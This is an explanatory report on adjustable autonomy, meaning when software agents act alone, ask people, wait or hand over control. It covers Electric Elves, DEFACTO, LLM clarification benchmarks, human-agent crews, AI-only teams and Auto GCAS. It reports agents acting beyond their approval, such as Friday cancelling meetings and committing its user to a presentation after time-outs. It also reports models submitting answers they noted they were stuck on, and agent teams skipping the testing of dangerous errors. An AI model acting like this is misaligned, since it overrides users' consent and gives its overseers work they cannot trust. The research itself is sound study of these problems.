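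Each person had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location, partly through a GPS device attached to a handheld computer, and sent questions to the user's workstation, handheld or phone. If the user was running late for a meeting, Friday could postpone it and inform the other attendees' agents. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would arrive on time. The user usually knew best but might not see the question, and the other attendees waited in the meeting room until the user or Friday decided.

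### The fixed rules of the first version

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (branching series of tests), one to choose the action and one to decide whether to ask the user.

Once this version had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in meeting rooms. The designers therefore added a limit: after five minutes without an answer, Friday acted alone. In round-the-clock use, the results included these:

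- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, again after a time-out.

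The limit was the same wherever the user was. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, but about an hour on a handheld. If answers arrive at a steady rate, 37 percent of the workstation answers and 92 percent of the handheld answers would have come too late. The limit also did not depend on what Friday would do next, so Friday waited no longer before cancelling a director's meeting than before moving a chat between colleagues. Friday might eventually have learned the difference from more examples, but it would have needed a great many, and the group would have had to live with its mistakes in the meantime.

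### Planning several handovers in advance

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single choice between acting and asking was too rigid. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers of one decision, with actions in between that allow more time. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for a delaying action such as postponing the meeting. The first version always used H(5)A, which gave the user five minutes to respond before the agent decided. Under HDA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if there is still no answer later.

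Because Friday can take a decision back, it can risk asking someone who knows the answer but is often away. Postponing a meeting disrupts everyone's day, but it may do less harm than leaving people waiting in a room or cancelling by mistake.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected value of several strategies with rough figures for their own office. A higher number is better.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask and wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
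|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10^17 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The very large losses come from an assumption that the penalty for delay grows exponentially, so only their sign means much. The other columns are more informative and show that asking first nearly triples the value when the user is in the office, but adds nothing when the user is away and a large meeting is waiting.

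### How the Markov decision process chose

Friday needed a way to pick a strategy for each situation and to change it when, say, the user left the office. The designers used a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions whose results are uncertain. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward or cost of each step. Friday's version worked like this:

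1. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, which combined the time left, the user's location, any answer from the user and any earlier postponements.
2. In each state Friday could ask, wait, postpone by various amounts, cancel, or announce that the user would or would not attend.
3. The designers estimated the probabilities, such as the chance that the user would answer in the next few minutes or walk from the office to the meeting room.
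4. They set rewards for a meeting that took place and for the user's attendance. They set costs for keeping people waiting, for moving the meeting and for disturbing the user. A phone message cost more than a box on a screen.
5. An algorithm gave every state a provisional value. It then went through the states repeatedly, adding the immediate reward of each action to the average value of the states that might follow, and kept the best total. Once the values settled, the best action in each state became Friday's policy.

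Under one resulting policy, Friday first asked the user, then waited, and in some circumstances then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes without approval. The calculation looked ahead, so it included the penalty for 50 small postponements before Friday made the first. The penalty also rose with each postponement of a meeting, and the designers made it infinite for the fourth.

Users could add their own constraints. Some users barred Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and some required it to ask them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting. The planner discarded any policy that broke a constraint, however high its reward. These constraints work almost like enforced limits, but they can fail if Friday has the wrong location for the user.

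### Seven months in use

Ten people used the rebuilt system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually decided on at least half of the delays by themselves. Group members sent each other very few emails about late arrivals. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and settled five without human help.

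None of the four kinds of failure happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. People also adjusted to the agents. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page.

This is a field report by people who built and used the system, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much time Electric Elves saved. It is better evidence about the failures, because the same people did the same kind of work with both versions and the worst errors stopped.

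The auctions also showed that planning on this scale is sometimes unnecessary. Research meetings resembled one another, so the best strategy hardly varied. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. This code would have closed three recorded auctions within hours of the original times. A fixed rule did badly for rescheduling meetings because the user's location and the stakes kept changing.

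### A rule for how long to wait

In the simplest case, which needs no planner, an agent has asked a person a question and can act alone at any moment. The person's answer is worth *Qh* and the agent's own decision is worth *Qa*. Answers arrive at a constant rate *r*, and by time *t* the delay has reduced the outcome's value by *W(t)*.

Consider one more short moment of waiting, *dt*. The chance that the answer arrives in it is *r dt*, and an answer improves the result by *Qh* − *Qa*. The moment also adds *W′(t) dt* to the cost, where *W′(t)* is the rate at which the cost is growing. The agent should therefore wait while

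*r*(*Qh* − *Qa*) > *W′(t)*.

If it waits until time *T* and then acts, the expected value is

*V(T)* = *Qa* + ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) [*r*(*Qh* − *Qa*) − *W′(t)*] d*t*,

where e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no answer has come by time *t*. The value stops rising at the moment when the bracket reaches zero, which gives the same rule.

Take a meeting that someone may need to cancel. A right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. The person is always right, so *Qh* = 10. The agent is right 80 percent of the time, so *Qa* = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Answers take five minutes on average, which makes *r* = 0.2 a minute, and the delay costs *W* = 0.05*t*². The cost then grows at a rate of 0.1*t*, and the agent should wait until

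0.1*t* = 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8, or *t* = 8 minutes.

There is an 80 percent chance of an answer by then. The plan has an expected value of about 8.0, compared with 6 for acting at once and 7.5 for waiting indefinitely.

A time limit makes sense here because each minute of delay does more harm than the one before. If every minute did the same harm, the comparison between acting and waiting would never change, and the agent should either act immediately or wait for as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a more general form.

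The rule also shows when the agent should delay. Suppose that at eight minutes it can postpone the meeting and restart the clock. Restarting is worth 8.0 and acting is worth 6, so postponing is better if its penalty is less than 2. If that penalty never rose, postponing would be better again at every later deadline, which is how an agent can end up moving a meeting 50 times.

### When the person is away or the action is permanent

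Changing one assumption at a time gives very different waits.

| Situation | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait 8 minutes, then act | 8.0 |
| Answers take an hour on average | Wait 40 seconds, then act | 6.0 |
| Even chance that the person is unreachable | Wait 2.9 minutes, then act | 6.5 |
| A wrong cancellation is permanent and costs 60 | Wait 20 minutes, then do nothing | 7.5 |
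| Someone can easily reverse a wrong cancellation | Wait 2 minutes, then act | 9.2 |

If the agent is certain that nobody will answer, *r* is zero and it should act at once. More often it is unsure, and each minute without an answer makes it more likely that the person is away. If there is an even chance at the start that the person is away, waiting the original eight minutes would be worth only 5.4, less than not asking at all.

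In the permanent case, the agent's own decision is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. Leaving the meeting alone is worth 0, so that fallback replaces *Qa* in the rule. The agent waits longer, and it does not cancel when time runs out. By contrast, the first version of Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting because nobody had replied.

The last row assumes that a reversed mistake is still worth 5, which raises *Qa* to 9. Waiting is then worth less than 0.2 more than acting at once, which hardly justifies interrupting anybody. The rule leaves out the burden of interrupting someone, although Friday's planner included it.

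### DEFACTO: one person and a team of fire engines

In Electric Elves, one agent waited for one user. Some of the same researchers then tried the idea with a team of agents in DEFACTO, a prototype for disaster response. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The Future of Disaster Response*, connected DEFACTO to a simulated city where fires spread from building to building. Agents controlled the fire engines, and someone had to decide which engine went to which fire.

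The researchers compared four arrangements: the agents made all the assignments, the person made them all, each agent passed the person the assignments it could not handle, or the agents did so only after the whole team had tried. Three volunteers each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with 4, 6 or 10 engines.

The person's involvement helped when there were four engines, but with ten, the agents alone saved more buildings than any arrangement that included the person, for two of the three volunteers. When agents passed tasks to the person, the team saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four for two volunteers, whereas the agents alone saved more buildings with every increase in engines.

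Schurr and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model in which a person makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. Any engines beyond that number wait for orders while the fire spreads, much as Waymo's cars waited for their overloaded helpers. Under this model, performance would level off, but it actually dipped at six engines and recovered at ten. The researchers did not explain the dip. With three volunteers and three runs behind each figure, some of it may be chance.

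Even so, the experiment contradicts the earlier finding from this line of research that human involvement always helps. A team could test how well a commander directs four engines before deciding how many assignments to send that commander in a larger fire. Saving buildings is also not the only goal. Schurr and colleagues suggest that the decision to enter a burning building to rescue someone should belong to the firefighter who would go in, and an agent's greater speed does not justify taking that decision away.

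### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's software agents face the established problems of adjustable autonomy: when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control. An agent built on a language model can phrase a question far better than Friday could, but it still has to notice that it needs to ask.

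In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they hid, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of necessary information. An agent would notice most of these problems only after it had started work. A simulated colleague supplied the information if the agent asked a specific enough question. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

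| Model and task | Given all the information | Had to ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% |

Newer models have replaced these, and the scoring is strict, because a single unresolved gap fails the task. Claude resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14 percent of the time, if the gaps were independent. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14 percent of the individual gaps, so it mostly went ahead on guesses. In 45 percent of one class of Claude's failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

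Training can improve how well a model asks for missing information. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each useful question and for the share of gaps it found, and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about recognising missing information.

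Other systems calculate whether a question is worth asking. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, includes a rule that compares the estimated need for help with the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 20 for an error, the robot asks whenever its estimate exceeds 5 percent. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent may interrupt the user and weighs an optional question by the answers that would change what the agent does. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question wastes the user's time, however uncertain the agent is.

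*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the waiting rule. Its agent considers several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer under each, and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and used about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a finished answer, it often estimated no benefit from asking first, as in the last row of the table of waits.

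The users in that test were language models, and they always replied. The method therefore doesn't address the problem Electric Elves started with, that a user might not reply. An agent in a real office would need to estimate both how much an answer would be worth and how likely the user is to give one.

### Where the assumptions fail

The waiting rule treats *Qh* as constant, but an answer can lose its value while the agent keeps working. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during the work. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the true goal after 10 percent of the work succeeded in 78 percent of cases. The success rate was 50 percent when they learned it after 30 percent of the work and 39 percent when they learned it after 70 percent, about the same as for agents that never learned it.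 Information about which data to use kept its value longer, but agents that received it near the end did worse than agents that never received it (25 percent succeeded, against 33 percent). The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The rule can allow for this if *Qh* is the value of an answer at that moment. If the answer in the meeting example loses 0.2 of its value each minute, the agent should wait 5.7 minutes instead of 8. Asking at the right time would be better still. Gulati and colleagues found that in 300 sessions in which agents were free to ask, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and GPT-5.2 asked in about half. GPT-5.2 asked on average 43 percent of the way through the work, which is late for a question about the goal.

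*Qa* is harder to know, because an agent that has missed a gap also overrates its own decision. If the agent in the example believes its decision is worth 9.5 when it is really worth 6, an otherwise correct calculation leads it to wait one minute, and the expected value falls from 8.0 to 6.7. Designers can estimate *Qa* from the agent's past decisions instead of asking the agent how confident it is, if the new task resembles the old ones.

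The rate *r* depends on other agents' requests, since Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that several requests at once make a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If four agents share one person's attention, each might have *r* = 0.05. Each should then give up after two minutes, with an expected value of 6.2, even though the person is working as fast as before. An agent that considers only its own question will wait too long and add to the queue.

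More requests can also make the answers worse. Friday's planner assumed that a user who answered was right, but people who supervise coding agents develop approval fatigue, which shows how far *Qh* can fall. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites the same danger and proposes that a system sort an agent's actions into those to carry out, those to ask about and those to refuse. The choice of person also matters. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), the results of a system that could defer to an expert depended on the expert's ability.

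Finally, the formula compares the quality of decisions but does not account for who has the authority to make them. It allows an agent to act after eight minutes of silence, even though a person who has not seen a request has not consented to it. Mirsky and colleagues want such models to include permissions, reversibility and people's availability, and want users to be able to set limits without specifying every action. When an agent needs consent, such as for a payment or a deletion, its options must not include acting alone. Its plan can then end only in an answer, a request to another person or a harmless default.

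## Experiments with a software pilot in a three-member crew

A good teammate passes on information before anyone asks for it. In experiments at Arizona State University, a software pilot seldom did this. The researchers gave the pilot's job to software in some crews and to people in others, then compared how the crews communicated and performed. In later experiments, they deliberately made the pilot fail.

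### The reconnaissance task

Three crew members fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. They sit apart and communicate only by text message. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the ideal exchange for each target:

1. The navigator, who plans the route, tells the pilot about the next target and its speed and altitude restrictions.
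2. The pilot, who controls the aircraft, agrees an altitude and airspeed with the photographer.
3. The photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good, so that the pilot can fly on.

These are hard dependencies, because each member's screens show only part of the information the crew needs. A crew starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses points for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with a warning or alarm showing.

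The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, perception and reasoning. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It came before today's language models and had trouble with free text, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for their messages.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program averaged a pilot score of 889, compared with 767 for people. But when it flew with human teammates, it scored lower as a pilot than human novices did. It could fly the aircraft well enough but was much worse at working with people.

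### Software, trained and novice pilots

The main experiment had 30 crews, ten for each kind of pilot, and every crew flew five missions. The navigator and photographer were always volunteers.

| Pilot | Average crew score | Change over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human | 398 | Improved |
| Software | 293 | Got worse |
| Novice human | 249 | No significant change |

The trained pilot was one of the experimenters, who followed a script for asking for and offering information at the right moments. Crews with this pilot did clearly better than the others. The difference between the software crews and the novice crews was not statistically significant, so the table does not show that software is better than a beginner. On a separate measure, which penalised time spent at each target and bad or missing photographs, the software crews did worst. In four missions, the software stopped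 interacting with its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate those scores statistically.

Crews with a software pilot also asked for information more often than they offered it, while both kinds of all-human crew did the opposite. The software could detect when it needed information, but it could do little to predict what its teammates would need next. Lematta (2019) reports in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* that the people seemed to copy the software's habit, and compares this with a simulation of hospital scheduling in which people shared fewer resources with an agent that shared less with them.

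Teams lose time when members wait to be asked for information. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews on the same task, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message. A photographer who has to ask for the altitude waits for two messages, the request and the reply, instead of one. One extra request for each of 12 targets would add about two minutes to a 40-minute mission, not counting typing time. The result also fits research on human teams. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams whose members volunteer information generally perform better than teams whose members do not.

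The trained pilot's good timing seems to have spread to the rest of the crew, just as the software's passivity did. The researchers call this entrainment. But the trained pilot also knew the task far better than the novices, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of good timing and experience.

### Why rigid and chaotic crews both struggle

The Arizona researchers also measured how regular each crew's communication was. For every minute of a mission, they recorded which of the three members had sent a message. They then looked for minutes with the same pattern, and calculated

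determinism = matching pairs of minutes that form part of a repeated sequence ÷ all matching pairs.

Suppose A, B and C stand for three patterns, such as "only the pilot wrote". If a crew's patterns over six minutes are A B C A B C, there are three matching pairs, all part of one repeated sequence, so the crew's determinism is 100 percent. If the patterns are A B C B A C, there are still three matching pairs, but no sequence repeats, so its determinism is zero.

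Crews with software pilots were the most regular, followed by trained crews and then novice crews. In three sample crews, determinism was 52 percent with a software pilot, 47 percent for the trained crew and 34 percent for the novice crew. The trained crews performed best, which suggests that a crew needs some regularity but not too much.

A plausible reason is that nobody in a chaotic crew can predict when the next piece of information will come or who will send it, while a rigid crew is predictable but keeps to its usual exchange when a new target appears or a screen fails. Some of the rigidity was also silence, since the regular stretches in the sample software crew tended to be those when nobody was writing.

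Rigidity may not have caused the poor scores, because the crews also had different pilots. A pilot that understands few messages could make a crew both rigid and slow. The measure also gives designers no target figure, since the sample crews with the software pilot and the trained pilot were only five points apart.

### What crews did when something failed

In the next experiment, 22 crews flew ten missions over two sessions, and the researchers caused failures from the second mission onwards. The volunteers believed that the pilot was a "synthetic" agent with limited ability to communicate, according to *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. In fact, it was a researcher in another room who followed a script. There were three kinds of failure:

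- In a display failure, the pilot or photographer lost information such as altitude or the distance to the target, and had to get it from a teammate.
- In a failure of the agent, the pilot misunderstood or failed to anticipate something. For example, it left a target before the photographer had taken the picture, or kept adjusting its altitude for the wrong target. A teammate had to notice and correct it.
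- In a hostile takeover, a simulated cyber-attack interfered with the mission. This happened only in the tenth and last mission.

Crews coped worst with the takeover. With practice, they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the agent's failures. This may be partly because a blank display is obvious, whereas a software pilot flying to the wrong place looks much like one flying to the right place.

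The researchers sorted the crews into eight strong, seven middling and seven weak ones, and counted the messages in which a member offered information, such as a status update or a suggestion. The table shows the average number per minute.

| Crews | No failure | Display failure | Failure of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Middling | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Weak | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

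All the crews offered more information when something went wrong, but only the strong ones offered much more when the agent was at fault. The strong crews also asked for more information, with requests rising from 0.81 a minute in normal flight to 1.63 when the agent failed. The researchers had expected good crews to ask less under pressure. The total number of messages did not differ between the groups, so the strong crews didn't do better just by writing more.

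In the final mission, one crew overcame every failure, including the takeover, and all three of its members wrote more during each one. In another crew, the navigator sent nothing while the agent was failing. That crew overcame the display failure but not the agent's failure or the takeover.

Lematta examined whether crews tried new ways of communicating, such as a message with new content or a new combination of sender and recipient. Strong crews tried more of these than middling crews, and crews generally tried more in missions that introduced a new kind of failure. Trying new ways of communicating is useful because a fixed procedure cannot cover every failure.

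It is less clear that the messages caused the success, because the researchers defined a strong crew partly by how many failures it overcame, and crews could overcome a failure only by exchanging information. The figures are more useful for describing a successful recovery than for estimating how much a few extra messages would help a weak crew.

### Training in coordination or in trust

If people pick up a teammate's habits, training might give them better ones. The Arizona researchers tested this with 30 crews, divided into three groups. In coordination training, the software pilot exchanged information at the right moments so that the two volunteers would learn to do the same. In trust training, volunteers learned about the software pilot's shortcomings. A control group received neither. All the crews then flew missions with failures of the displays and of the software pilot.

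After coordination training, crews offered more information relative to how much they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Trust training kept the volunteers' trust in the agent steadier over time, but crews that received it performed no better than the control group.

Trust and performance tend to go together. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), the weakest crews trusted the agent less than the others did. But a crew may distrust an agent because the missions are going badly, in which case protecting the crew's trust would not improve the missions. Coordination training also gave crews something to do when a pilot left too early, whereas knowing that this sometimes happens does not tell a photographer what to write.

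### When the agent is a hidden human

Only one of the four experiments put people together with a real software pilot.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Who or what flew the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers told that the pilot was software or human | 60 | Always a human volunteer |
| Three kinds of pilot | 70 | Software in 10 of the 30 crews |
| Injected failures | 44 | A researcher acting as software |
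| Training | 60 | A researcher acting as software |

When a hidden human plays the software pilot, researchers can make the pilot fail in the same way at the same target for every crew, which real software will not do reliably. Cooke also argued in a 2019 talk that the method lets the team's needs guide the agent's development. Researchers can find out what a pilot should say before anyone writes the program.

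The experiment on what volunteers believed shows that simply calling a pilot software has some effect. Cooke and colleagues had 20 crews fly with a human pilot and told half of the crews that the pilot was software. The navigators and photographers who were told this liked the pilot more and felt less burdened by the last mission. Members of their crews also made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. The two groups of crews performed almost equally well. Afterwards, 90 percent of the navigators and photographers who had been told the pilot was software said they had suspected a human. Being asked may have given them the idea, but some had probably guessed.

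The experiments are reasonable evidence of how people react to a teammate that falls silent or misunderstands them. Because a hidden human played the software pilot, they are much weaker evidence of how often a crew could rescue a real agent. In the script, a pilot with the wrong altitude corrected it as soon as a teammate repeated the right one, but a real program might misunderstand the correction too. The researchers also chose failures that a crew could fix by sending the right message.

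The finding that the agent seldom offered information comes from real software, but from a single program that is now old. A current language model would understand the volunteers' messages without a template, but it would still have to work out what a photographer needs to know next. Nobody has repeated the comparison with a language model.

### A planning agent whose orders people could reject

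In DEFACTO, software agents passed decisions to a person. Researchers at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham tested a planning agent that instead gave orders to people. The test used real people and real software in a game about a disaster.

In *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, Jiang, Fischer and colleagues had 16 volunteers play a rescue game outdoors in two sessions. The players had to carry virtual casualties and supplies to safety as a virtual radioactive cloud spread. Each rescue needed two players with particular roles. Fuel, for example, needed a soldier and a transporter. A planning agent assigned each player a partner and a target by phone, and the player could accept or reject the assignment. A person at headquarters could see the cloud and send messages to everyone.

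In simulations beforehand, the planner had completed 71 percent of the tasks and kept every responder alive, while a simpler method completed 41 percent and lost them all. But the simulated responders changed partners without complaint. Real players often did not:

| What the instruction required | Instructions | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new task with the same partner | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| A new partner after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
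| Interrupting a task, usually to change partners | 18 | 4 (22%) |

Players were reluctant to leave someone they were working with, and they followed only one of 17 instructions to join someone far away. In one case, the planner instructed a player to join a partner who was out of sight, but she stayed beside the existing group until somebody pointed out that the partner was looking for her. By the time the two met, the planner had given the partner another task.

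Because of this reluctance, a plan that would save time if players followed it can waste time instead. Suppose a new pairing saves 60 seconds if both players accept it, but they waste 30 seconds discussing it if they don't. Each instruction then saves an average of 15 seconds if players follow half of them, but wastes about 10 seconds if they follow 22 percent. A planner that accounted for this would leave most pairs unchanged until they had finished.

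The reject button did not work as players expected either. It stopped the planner from assigning the rejected target to that player for a minute and triggered a new plan for everyone, which could interrupt other pairs. Some players thought it would restore the previous plan, and others thought it would give them a new partner. One pair eventually agreed to ignore every instruction.

Headquarters was in a weaker position than the players. The person there had the best view of the danger but no way to change the plan. Headquarters sent 16 messages about tasks or partners, and players carried out five. At one point, it warned that a target was unreachable, and four seconds later the planner assigned that target to two players, who decided to try anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting headquarters edit assignments directly, reassigning both partners at the same time and avoiding interruptions,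 but they did not test these changes.

The trial included no sessions without the planner, so it does not show whether the planner helped overall. Players completed 21 of the 30 tasks they accepted and rescued only two targets without an instruction, so they relied on the planner for routine assignments.

### Teams made up only of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 tested no people at all, but they examined the same problem of who notices trouble and who acts on it.

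In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents built software that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice.

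A team of agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, wrote software that missed more sepsis cases than software written by a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

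Each programmer had one part of the software to build. The transcripts show that teams tested the complete system less often than a single agent did, found fewer of its dangerous errors and were less likely to fix those they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the models, and fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, and the evidence was weaker for the news task.

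Group chats, mutual reviews, and telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. The lead could change any file, including other agents' work, while reviewers could only comment. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable measure.

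In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent acted for a different simulated user, and the users competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The study compared these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

The coordinator usually did better than separate agents. When agents running Claude Opus 5 shared a computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for separate agents that could message one another. Many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen.

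More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only read shared notes and the calendar did better than agents that could also message each other. Often an agent already had the facts about an urgent patient but did not book the appointment. Clear instructions to book the patient the same day, act on information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised the success rate from about 70 to 95 percent. The coordinator reached 84 percent, but it did not receive those instructions.

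Agents that placed group food orders and made bookings had a different problem. In each scenario, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent often paid without reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders and bookings that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 45 percent of cases when they just tried again, 47 percent when only a lead agent could complete the purchase, and 73 percent when the purchase was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

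## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a system that takes control from the pilot

Players in the disaster game could accept or reject the planner's instructions, but a fighter pilot who has passed out can do neither, and the aircraft may hit the ground within seconds. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it out of the dive and returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16 fighters since late 2014.

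### Why warnings were not enough

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Some of these pilots lose consciousness because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Others lose their sense of which way is up. In cloud, the inner ear gets used to a slow roll and stops registering it, so a banked aircraft can feel level. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a June 2020 flight in which an F-22 pilot was concentrating on a display while the aircraft rolled to 135 degrees and dived at about 600 mph. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive about 2,600 feet above the ground.

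The Air Force had tried warnings first. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to react and manoeuvre, but early warnings often sounded when there was no danger. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that pilots learned to ignore them. Hospital staff ignore sepsis alerts in much the same way. Other pilots missed a warning because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. More training did not prevent these crashes, and neither total nor recent flying experience affected how often they happened.

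### How the recovery works

Engineers began developing the system in the 1980s with a radar that measured only the height directly below the aircraft. Since 1992 it has used a digital map of the terrain, so it can also detect a mountain ahead. Griffin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull-up, in which the pilot feels five times their normal weight.
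2. Using the GPS position, it scans the map ahead in a fan shape that bends into any turn. In a steep dive, it scans all around, because the aircraft could come out in any direction.
3. It divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. It compares the predicted path with this profile. If they touch anywhere, the autopilot starts the recovery.
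5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

The software predicts the escape path rather than the aircraft's current path. A pilot can dive straight at a hillside and the system will not intervene as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill.

The height needed for a pull-up depends strongly on speed. Gravity uses up about one of the five g, which leaves about four to bend the path upwards. An aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle *γ* therefore loses roughly

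*v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) ÷ (4 × 32.2) feet,

with the speed in feet per second.

Over the Pacific on 2 March 2021, an F-22 pilot lost sight of the other aircraft in a practice dogfight and flew into a dive while looking for it. The Air Force Safety Center gave Popular Science enough figures to estimate the times:

- Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed about 800 mph. The aircraft was losing about 785 feet a second, so it would have hit the water in less than six seconds.
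- The formula predicts that the pull-up would use about 2,740 feet. The aircraft's lowest point was 1,730 feet, so it actually used 2,790.
- By this estimate, the recovery could have started about two seconds later. The F-22's version starts early because it uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, whereas the F-16 and F-35 versions follow the terrain.

A warning would have had to come before that last moment. If a pilot needed two seconds to notice, understand and pull up, the aircraft would descend another 1,570 feet. Pilots on low-level missions fly within that margin on purpose, so a warning that allowed for it would often sound when nothing was wrong. At half the speed, the same pull-up needs only about 690 feet, so a warning at one fixed height would suit few dives.

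### Three rules in order of priority

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements, and a higher one always overrides a lower one:

1. Do no harm. In the wording of Air Combat Command, which provides most US fighter forces, the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
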